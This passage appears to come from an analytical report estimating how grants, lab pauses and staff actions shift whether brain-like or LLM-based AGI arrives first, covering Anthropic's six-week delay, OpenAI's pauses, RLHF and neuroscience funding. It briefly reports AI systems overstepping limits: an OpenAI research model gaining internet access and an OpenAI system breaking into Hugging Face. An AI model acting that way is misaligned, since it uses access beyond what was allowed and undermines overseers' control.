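The density at zero measures how likely a near tie is. At 0.03 per year, a year of acceleration adds about 3 percentage points.

Take someone who expects brain-like AGI ten years after LLM-based AGI, with a standard deviation of eight years. On a normal distribution, this person gives brain-like AGI an 11 per cent chance of coming first. The density at zero is

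[1 / (8 × √(2π))] × e^(−(10/8)²/2) ≈ 0.023 per year

A shift of 24 days is 0.066 of a year, so it raises that chance by about 0.15 percentage points. A shift of 7.5 months raises it by about 1.4 points. Other beliefs about the gap give very different results:

| Expected gap and standard deviation | Chance that brain-like AGI comes first | Effect of 24 days (percentage points) | Effect of 7.5 months (percentage points) |
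|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, 8 years | 11% | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 20 years, 8 years | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10 years, 3 years | 0.04% | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| −10 years, 3 years | 99.96% | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 0 years, 8 years | 50% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0 years, 2 years | 50% | 1.3 | 12 |

Someone who is sure which route will come first puts very little probability density on a gap of zero between the two arrival dates, so by their estimate a grant or a researcher has very little influence on the order. The estimated influence is greatest for someone who is confident of a close finish, though such confidence is unusual when neither technology exists yet. Someone who is very uncertain about the gap should still expect some influence, because a near tie remains possible.

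A normal distribution also assumes that both routes eventually succeed. If someone gives a 70 per cent chance to Byrnes's view that LLMs never become AGI, and otherwise expects the ten-year gap with the eight-year standard deviation, the order can change only in the remaining 30 per cent of cases, which reduces the 1.4 points to about 0.4.

This calculation should use the gap that would exist if LLM-based AGI did not help develop brain-like AGI. Suppose LLM-based AGI arrives first and invents brain-like AGI six months later. The dates are close only because of that help, so bringing human research forward by seven months would not have made brain-like AGI come first.

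Binder applies the same reasoning to a different race. He imagines a worldwide moratorium on AGI that could collapse in any month, while people need twelve months to build working emulations. He guesses that spending $100 million in advance would shorten that work by 0.3 months. Even at the collapse rate at which this helps most, it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the chance that the emulations are finished before the moratorium collapses.

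### What would have happened anyway

The estimate so far counts every dollar as new funding, but another funder might have paid for the same project, or the same scientist might have done the work with other money. If d is the share of the money that displaces other funding, the formula should use x × (1 − d) instead of x. The 24 days then become 12 at d = 0.5 and 2.4 at d = 0.9.

Displacement can be high in ordinary science. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied successful and unsuccessful applications made between 1980 and 2000 for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They consider this consistent with a competitive funding market, in which scientists who miss one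 grant can often find another.

The study does not show that 93 per cent of any grant is displaced. Most of these scientists would have published a good deal without the grant, and a count of papers is a poor measure of their importance. They were also established biomedical researchers with several possible sources of money, whereas someone with an unfashionable idea about how the cortex learns may have only one.

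That was more clearly true of the brain-like route before Astera and Flourish announced their funding. If a safety-motivated funder now supports a scientist whom Astera or Flourish would gladly hire, it may be saving them money. They would presumably spend that money on their next-best project, so the grant's effect would be whatever that project adds. The funder has more influence when it supports work that Astera and Flourish would turn down. A grant can also attract other people's money by showing that an idea works, in which case d is negative and the formula understates the effect.

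### Paying scientists to change subject

A funder can reduce displacement by drawing people from other fields, but this is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how scientists responded when the NIH set money aside for particular topics. He compared the stated aims of each competition with the scientists' earlier publications, then looked at who applied. From their choices, he inferred how much money would compensate them for moving away from familiar work.

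Closeness to a scientist's previous research mattered far more than the amount on offer. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the closest 1 per cent of matches had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a "qualitatively small" change of direction required an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funds.

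Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that scientists would need to expect about $4 million in total to change their work by 30 per cent, while the competitions he studied typically set aside $2–3 million. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, illustrates a change of that size with a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same research animal and approach. Moving from vision research to general learning algorithms, or from training LLMs to studying the cortex, would be a much larger change.

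At $4 million each, $100 million would persuade 25 scientists to make a change as small as the vaccine researcher's. That change might not last. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals, some of whom missed out on funding because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who needs ten years of work on the brain-like route would probably have to keep paying.

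Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and that this may more than offset the extra cost. But Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that research tends to have less impact the further it departs from its author's previous work. This holds across fields, career stages and kinds of funding. A first-rate vision scientist who switches to designing learning algorithms may therefore do only ordinary work for some years.

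Scientists who already want to work on brain-like learning are cheap to support, but many of them would do that work without the grant. A grant is more likely to add research if it goes to scientists who would otherwise do something else, but they cost more and start at a disadvantage. Doctoral students may be the best compromise because they have not yet specialised and have less to give up, although they take years to train.

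The formula can include both problems. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year for ten years, a billion dollars in all. Suppose also, as a guess, that half of the work would have happened anyway and that half of the remainder goes on the cost of changing subject. The route then gains the equivalent of $25 million a year, and at λ = 0.5 brain-like AGI arrives about a month earlier. For someone who expects the ten-year gap with the eight-year standard deviation, the billion dollars raises the chance that brain-like AGI comes first by about 0.2 percentage points.

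## Can safety-motivated actors move the date of LLM-based AGI?

The people with the most control over when LLM-based AGI arrives work at the companies building it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had chosen to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters who modelled the decision estimate that it will postpone dangerous AI by two or three days.

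Anthropic accounts for very roughly a tenth of the world's spending on AI research. If even Anthropic would change so little by delaying a major training run, a donor with a few million dollars is unlikely to achieve more by the same means. But the forecast covers only the delay's direct effect, not how rivals and governments might respond.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic moved the run from November to January to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,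 partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses this model to estimate a median delay of 2–3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. That is 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days Anthropic would have lost if all its progress had stopped for six weeks, equivalent to losing about that share of its progress while the run was on hold.

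Most of the difference comes from the research that Anthropic did not stop. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) analyzes a proposed limit on how good pretrained models may become, but much of its reasoning applies whenever companies restrict pretraining alone. Researchers keep finding better training methods, and they can use them all at once when the restriction ends. A run that starts in January should produce a better model than the same run would have produced in November. Developers can also keep improving existing models in the later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that this alone could produce an AI as good at AI research as the best people.

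The estimate of 2–3 days therefore depends on how much pretraining holds back other work. If Byrnes is right that pretraining supplies nearly all of an LLM's ability, later training can make up for less of the lost time, and Anthropic reaches AGI later. At the extreme, nothing Anthropic does during the six-week delay helps it afterwards, and it loses all six weeks. Even then, the first AGI would be delayed by no more than Anthropic's lead over the next lab. If that lead is four weeks, the other lab would reach AGI four weeks after Anthropic would have without the delay.

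Anthropic has also made a shorter commitment that could delay AGI more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future ones more capable. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work, the milestone closest to AGI as defined here, by about four weeks. The wait recurs with each new model and restricts AI's contribution to its own improvement, which is what makes progress accelerate.

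Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months. The delay is this short because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

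Some people doubt that Anthropic gave up even six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a blog post, points out that no outsider saw the original date or can check when the run begins. But the post accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one generation of models, in which case it might have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway.

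### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped a wider range of work for a shorter time. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 18 August, it had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. The two pauses add up to about 25 days, but OpenAI must have lost less progress than that because both covered only part of its research.

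These pauses may have slowed progress more per day than Anthropic's delay did, because reinforcement learning is among the later stages of training that Larsen and colleagues think could greatly improve existing models. But the September pause was a response to an incident, so it is weak evidence that safety-motivated people can persuade a lab to slow down before something goes wrong.

### What rivals and governments do in response

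An action with a tiny direct effect can matter if it makes a larger slowdown more likely. Suppose Anthropic's delay raises the chance of a year-long slowdown across the industry by one percentage point. That would postpone LLM-based AGI by 3.7 days on average, more than the modelled direct effect of Anthropic's delay. People who want a lab to pause alone are therefore counting mainly on others to follow.

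*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats Anthropic's earlier argument that if one lab paused, another company would take the lead and the wider deliberation that is needed still wouldn't happen. Supporters of a unilateral pause reply that if a leading company gave up money for safety, its rivals would come under great pressure and politicians would take notice. A lab can probably do this only once, which is a reason to wait until others seem likely to join.

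Companies copy some of each other's safety practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. In September, he promised to give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise.

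But a company gives up little progress by using evaluators. Holding back a model sacrifices more, and rivals seem less willing to copy that. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by withholding its Mythos model from February to June. It could have lost that lead only if other companies kept advancing.

Governments have given a mixed response to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. But Donald Trump refused, and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". By the end of November, a White House accord nevertheless recommended steps on evaluators similar to Anthropic's. The accord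 is some movement on oversight, but it doesn't slow anyone down.

If the American labs did slow down together, Chinese labs might slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. A lab that paused alone would do little to slow its followers, because they could still learn from the other leading labs.

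Employees had raised the idea of slowing down before Amodei did. In July 2026, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the technical and governance tools to be ready in case they were needed, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) attributes much of the letter's success to this distinction, because people could sign without agreeing on when to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. On the same day, Altman told an interviewer that it might be necessary to pace AI development, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, which puts the eventual number of signatories above 1,300.

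Two months later, Amodei used the letter's phrase in the title of his essay, and by the end of November he had announced the delay. The letter probably made it easier for an executive to talk about slowing down. But its effect is hard to isolate, because news also emerged on 21 July that an OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Amodei gave that incident as a reason for his proposal.

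### Did human-feedback training speed LLMs up?

Safety-motivated researchers may already have accidentally brought LLM-based AGI closer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn LLMs into assistants, grew partly out of safety research. In 2017, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared pairs of short clips about 900 times, choosing the better attempt each time. OpenAI later applied the method to LLMs, including ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

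Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He argued that researchers could hardly study the harder problems of supervising capable AI until they had a basic method working. He also thought RLHF had added little to companies' revenue so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more valuable, but thought this made it more certain that someone else would have developed it, which means displacement was high in the terms used here.

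Christiano also argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated LLMs for longer, and investment would have jumped when they noticed their mistake. Forecasters call this kind of unused progress an overhang. If he was right, avoiding RLHF would have delayed progress at first, but faster progress later, when the models were more dangerous, would have undone part of the delay.

Critics thought Christiano greatly underestimated RLHF's commercial effect. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments that RLHF was an important part of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had drawn in huge investment and pushed Google into a race. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

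There is evidence for both views. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to those from an ordinary LLM more than 100 times its size, so the method made models much more useful. But Google had already trained a capable chatbot, LaMDA, without reinforcement learning, though it had not released it widely. Some company would probably have launched a popular chatbot within a year or two, so the disputed contribution is a matter of months. If even one month carried through to the arrival of AGI, the effect would be far larger than the modelled effect of Anthropic's delay.

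Reinforcement learning has become much more important since 2023, but much of its growth has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check without human ratings. Companies had strong reasons to develop that kind of training whether or not safety researchers had worked on RLHF. This supports Christiano's displacement argument for the later advances, but it doesn't show how much earlier ChatGPT arrived because of his work.

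### Would faster language-model agents be so bad?

Christiano's organisation tested language-model agents, which are LLMs that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Publishing the results could help companies improve these agents, but in July 2023 Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that faster progress on agents was neutral or perhaps even good.

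Christiano expected agents to be a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI because they break work into steps that people can read, which makes them easier to check than an equally capable single network produced by opaque training. He also thought agents were weak at the time partly because few people had invested in them. Companies would make the easy improvements eventually, and making them early would leave less room for a sudden jump later. But he was unsure about the overall effect, because progress on agents would also attract investment and leave less time to respond to risks. He advised against deliberately speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

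The expected investment arrived. METR, an evaluation group that began as part of Christiano's organisation, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But agents now help build their successors, a downside to which Christiano gave much less weight than extra investment. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is even roughly right, better agents directly shorten the remaining research, which makes it harder to call progress on agents neutral.

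Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking in a personal capacity in November, he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). This is compatible with the 2023 argument, because someone who fears a sudden jump near the end can accept faster progress early on and still want to slow down once dangerous systems are close. Larsen and colleagues, who favour slowing down now, also take overhangs seriously, but they reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand.

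### How much can outsiders, staff and labs do?

Anthropic has also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports. If all of them had been improving capabilities, the move took about 3 per cent of its technical staff off that work. Technical staff make up about a quarter of its research costs, so its effort on capabilities falls by about 0.8 per cent. At λ = 0.5, and with AGI two years away, this delays Anthropic by about three days, roughly as long as the pretraining delay.

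An outside funder who wanted to delay LLM-based AGI could try to hire 100 people away from Anthropic. At Anthropic's average of $1.2 million a year each, this would cost $240 million over two years, and Anthropic would presumably replace them. Any ordinary donor would have a negligible effect this way. Donors who wanted to speed LLMs up would also have little effect, since spending $100 million a year for ten years would bring the date forward by at most 2.4 days.

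Outsiders have more influence when they produce evidence or policy proposals. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, less than one person-year of work, and their report led many forecasters to revise their estimates. Such work needs the companies' permission, because the law does not yet require them to let METR in. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a small organisation, published a proposal in July to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted it, the effect would be very large. We can only guess how likely they are to do so and how much one nonprofit raises the chance, so the case that outsiders have negligible influence is much weaker here than it is for research funding.

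On the same assumptions, a single employee who quits takes away about 40 minutes of progress. If a tenth of the technical staff at every frontier lab stopped work, the loss would be about nine days, not counting any replacements the labs hired. Employees can do more by speaking up. Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting a rollout may not delay AGI, since research can continue, but it shows that staff can sometimes change what a lab does.

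Labs can change the date by months if they act together. Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. This delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

A safety-motivated lab can also bring AGI closer by competing. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety practices justifies it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. If Anthropic's years of competition have brought AGI forward by even one month, it would take about a dozen delays like this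 one to offset that.

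## Could a small funder bring brain-like AGI forward or hold it back?

A small funder has a better chance of changing when brain-like AGI arrives than when LLM-based AGI does, because the brain-like AGI field is small and many of its experiments are cheap. If progress depends on total effort, as the estimates so far assume, $10 million a year for ten years brings brain-like AGI forward by a few weeks. But if the field mainly lacks one idea, a grant to the right person could change the date by years.

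### Why one idea might be enough

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that human intelligence depends on a fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a rather small genome. Humans invented farming and computers with a brain design that has evolved little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and the simulations based on them have no practical use.

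Byrnes thinks progress now depends on researchers who try out ideas on toy models and publish the results, which costs very little. Once one of them has an algorithm that is clearly relevant to AGI, meaning that it does impressive things LLMs can't, he guesses that superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, puts the same step at millions of person-years. He expects the step to take at most two years. It might take no time if a single training run goes from unimpressive to superintelligent.

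Byrnes bases this guess on the lack of imitation in his design. A brain-like system can't become useful early by copying people, so he thinks any flaw that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from being useful. Most of the work would therefore come before outsiders noticed anything. If researchers got stuck after that, they could look for missing details in the roughly 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

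### How much computing would it take?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, could run human-level AGI at human speed once developers have had about three years to make the algorithm efficient. He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals pass through the brain's synapses each second. If each signal corresponds to one arithmetic operation, a computer needs at most 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the card can perform 8.3 × 10¹³. The requirement could be much lower, because a program can use the brain's method without simulating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

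Other estimates are higher. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed, which would take about 12 million of these cards.

Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on the card. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised this to 100 gigabytes, about four times the card's own memory, but kept his 75 per cent estimate. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, thinks training would take around 1,000 graphics processors, mainly because of memory.

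A small laboratory could afford to rent even 1,000 processors. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects training a brain-like AGI to need a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this in 23 days at full speed. Renting them would cost about $11,000 at $2 an hour per chip, the price Binder uses in his memo on brain emulation. At the same price, a thousand chips would cost $1.4 million for a month.

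The cost difference matters more in the search for the algorithm than in the final run, because the search may take hundreds of attempts. A university group could afford hundreds of attempts at $11,000 each, but even one hundred at $1.4 million each would use up more than half of what Astera and Flourish spend in a year. How much a small grant can buy therefore depends on whether a toy model is enough to show that an idea works.

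### Reasons to expect slower progress

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt expects weaker versions of a brain-like algorithm to arrive first and to need enormous computers. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to reach strongly superhuman play at Go as to reach a skilled human's level. If he is right, a small laboratory might find the crucial idea, but companies with data centres would probably turn it into AGI.

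Another commenter suggests that the brain might rely on about 20 innovations. Evolution works by small improvements, so each innovation was probably useful when it appeared, and an AI with only some of them might already be worth having. Finding one would then complete only a fraction of the work needed for AGI. A third commenter replies that people who copy a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece. In that case, progress could look sudden even if it required many discoveries.

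The history of LLMs gives some support to the idea that a few discoveries matter most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements to how these models learn. Most brought small gains that did not grow with model size. Together they raised training efficiency by a factor of less than ten, and accounted for less than 10 per cent of the total improvement at the scale of the largest models in 2025. Much of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows as models get larger.

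Byrnes discusses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks they favour his view that researchers soon get close to the best any one approach can do, so a new approach could advance very quickly. He calls this fairly weak evidence and notes that he has never trained an LLM. The results are also a problem for his account of cheap research, because tests on toy models understate the value of an idea whose advantage grows with model size. Someone with one graphics card might therefore find the right algorithm and give up on it.

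### Would a funder know whom to support?

A discovery can depend on one person without giving funders much influence. Suppose 300 people are searching for the missing algorithm, each equally likely to find it. Suppose also that the chance of success is the same every year and that the average wait is 15 years, the middle of Byrnes's range for when superintelligent brain-like AI might arrive.

If one of the 300 stopped, the average wait for the algorithm would grow by 18 days. Whoever eventually found it would have brought it forward by an average of 15 years, because the other 299 would still have had nearly the whole search ahead of them. But that person can be identified only in hindsight, so a funder choosing among the 300 beforehand can expect a delay of 18 days for each person who stops.

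The real gap between the first discoverer and the next would probably be shorter. Researchers read the same papers and use the same tools, so several may be close to an answer at once. This makes the first discoverer even less important.

A funder could still bring the discovery forward by 16 months by supporting 30 additional researchers at $1 million a year each, including computing, for a total of about $400 million. If duplication wastes about half the benefit of the extra effort (λ = 0.5), the gain falls to 8 months. With 3,000 people already searching, the same 30 researchers would save only 54 days, or 27 days at λ = 0.5. The effect depends as much on how many people are already searching seriously as on the size of the grant, and nobody has a good count of them.

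To beat these averages, a funder would have to recognise the best researchers early. That would be hard by Byrnes's own account, which describes a field full of incompatible theories, none of which has produced an impressive program. A clear sign of success would come when at most two years of work remained. If a 15-person team then had 30 person-years of work left, doubling its size would save at most one year, and many investors might want to pay for that by then.

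Funders may have some ability to identify talent. A funder who could pick researchers twice as likely as average to succeed would have twice the effect. But if progress depends on an idea that most experts have missed, the experts who advise funders may be poor judges of who will have it.

### What earlier attempts gave to AI

The most direct test of whether money can uncover the brain's algorithms is MICrONS, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* describes the programme's aim as revolutionising machine learning by working out these algorithms. The agency wanted software that could learn from a single example or pick out the objects in a complicated scene with close to human skill.

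IARPA committed $100 million to three teams, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* (2016). This included an $18.7 million contract for the Allen Institute (2016) and $12 million over five years for a Carnegie Mellon University project. The teams planned to record neurons in a cubic millimetre of a rodent's cortex, then trace the connections between them. Computer scientists would use the results to choose among the millions of ways to turn a theory of the brain into working code. David Mumford, a mathematician outside the project, praised the plan for collecting data but told Scientific American that he was more sceptical about transferring the results to artificial networks.

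Ten years on, his doubt looks justified. The neuroscience had succeeded by 2025, but the benefit to AI was still mostly a hope. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published that April, describes recordings from about 75,000 neurons in one mouse, along with a map of more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. More than 150 researchers at 22 institutions took part, according to Princeton University (2025). In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, John Ngai writes that the work "will likely also inform AI models".

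Brain recordings have improved machine learning in small experiments. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li and colleagues trained a network to treat two pictures as similar when a mouse's visual cortex responded to them similarly. The network became better at recognising pictures that contained random noise or had been altered to fool it. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) describes this study and related work with monkeys. Li's team used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny images, so the result is far from the one-shot learning IARPA wanted.

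MICrONS did better commercially. A former manager of the programme writes in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* that its researchers founded 12 companies, which raised $170 million and brought their owners $350 million when sold. These sums show that the programme created valuable technology and skills, but not that these included a learning algorithm from the cortex. The manager now proposes a private institute with at least $1 billion, and predicts that it could use principles from the brain to improve language models' reasoning. That improvement would work against a funder who hoped to help brain-like AGI overtake LLMs.

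The Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013, had far more money and a different plan, which was to simulate the human brain. Many neuroscientists objected that too little was known to make this worthwhile, and the project later concentrated on shared databases and research tools. It had cost about €600 million when it ended in 2023, although Scientific American had called it a $2 billion investment in 2016. It supported computer chips modelled on neurons, which may eventually save energy, but it produced no learning method that the leading AI companies use.

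Private companies have had trouble sticking with brain-like AI. In 2017, Vicarious, Dileep George's earlier company, published a CAPTCHA-breaking program loosely based on the visual cortex. The company then turned to industrial robots, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022. Jeff Bezos, who now backs Flourish, had invested in Vicarious.

Numenta has kept to its original question, how the neocortex learns, for longer. Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded it in 2005. His theory is that each of the cortex's many columns learns its own models of objects and that the columns reach a shared conclusion. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, is developing open-source software based on this theory, but its demonstrations are still simple compared with what LLMs can do. For a time, Numenta also sold software that used ideas from the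 brain to run transformers more cheaply on ordinary processors, so its research helped the LLM route before it produced anything like AGI.

Imbue changed direction more completely. Under its earlier name, Generally Intelligent, it studied how agents could learn in simulated worlds. By the time it raised $200 million in 2023 from investors including Astera, it was training large language models to reason, and it later moved to tools for programmers who work with AI agents. Imbue was never closely based on neuroscience, but its history is still a warning to funders that a company can switch to a more profitable route after receiving their money.

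### How much does AI owe to neuroscience?

In a memo, Binder classifies 20 major developments in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. He finds a strong influence in only two, the original concept of a neural network (1958) and the convolutional network (1989). A convolutional network detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image and combines them into larger ones, an arrangement that follows what neuroscientists had learned about the visual system. Five more developments have a weak connection to neuroscience, including attention, a technique for weighting the parts of a network's input by how much they matter. He finds no meaningful influence in the other 13, which include transformers, scaling laws and backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network.

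The Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman reached a similar conclusion in 2024, arguing that in the usual examples ideas mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience. He points out that even convolutional networks never worked quite like the brain, because they apply one set of learned connections to every part of the image. The brain has no known way to copy connections from place to place, so each patch of visual cortex apparently has to learn to detect edges for itself.

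Demis Hassabis and three colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, gave neuroscience more credit in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). One of their examples is experience replay, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again later. DeepMind used it in the system that learned to play Atari games, and Hassabis and his colleagues connect it to the way the hippocampus replays memories during rest. They also argue that evidence that the brain uses something similar to an existing method gives engineers a reason to keep working on that method.

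Hassabis and his colleagues are well placed to know what inspired DeepMind, but a method inspired by neuroscience might have come just as soon without it. Computer scientists had used experience replay by 1992, so Binder lists it among the weak connections. A resemblance between a method and the brain is weaker evidence still, because people can notice it long after engineers have found the method by other means. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), for example, write that the transformer's attention mirrors processes in the cortex.

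A better example for anyone trying to influence which kind of AGI comes first is temporal-difference learning, in which a program adjusts its predictions of reward whenever a later prediction is higher or lower. Richard Sutton published the method in 1988, drawing on psychology and mathematics. Nearly a decade later, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons behave much as the method would predict. So a computer scientist can develop a brain-like algorithm before neuroscientists know that the brain uses it. Someone who wants brain-like AGI sooner might do better to fund reinforcement learning research than more recordings of the cortex.

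### Why past failures are weak evidence about a breakthrough

This record makes steady contributions from neuroscience look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a rare discovery. Under Binder's model of a 20 per cent chance per decade of a breakthrough worth five years, the chance of no breakthrough in the 37 years since convolutional networks would be 44 per cent.

Suppose someone in 1989 had thought Binder's model was as likely as one in which neuroscience would never produce another breakthrough. After 37 years without one, they should still give Binder's model a 30 per cent chance. The record is much stronger evidence against more optimistic models. If the chance of a breakthrough were 50 per cent per decade, there would be only an 8 per cent chance of going 37 years without one.

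The five projects provide little evidence on this question. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a crucial algorithm, there would be a 77 per cent chance that all five failed. They also had different aims. The Human Brain Project mainly built simulations and tools, and Imbue moved to LLMs. MICrONS published its main results only last year, so researchers have had little time to learn from them.

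Even if a breakthrough is possible, funding it may be a poor use of money. Suppose the 20 per cent chance comes from spending $1.5 billion a year on relevant neuroscience, or $15 billion over the decade. If every dollar is equally likely to pay for the discovery, $100 million buys about a 0.13 per cent chance of advancing AI by five years. The average advance is 2.4 days, three times Binder's central estimate of 0.8 days, but the grant would change nothing about 749 times out of 750.

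Those 2.4 days are for AI as a whole. If the discovery is the one brain-like AGI still needs, it would bring brain-like AGI forward by more than five years, perhaps by decades. A donor who cares about which kind of AGI comes first therefore has more reason to make the bet than one who cares only about when the first AGI arrives. But the discovery could also improve LLMs.

### Can a funder hold the route back?

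Byrnes wants AGI delayed. He is a research fellow at Astera, according to his LessWrong profile, though he works on safety and not on building the algorithm. He doubts anyone can do much to hold back the brain-like route. If training needs so little computing, tens of thousands of people and organisations will be able to build a superintelligence once the method is known. Controls on large data centres would miss most of them, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to restrict research on toy models.

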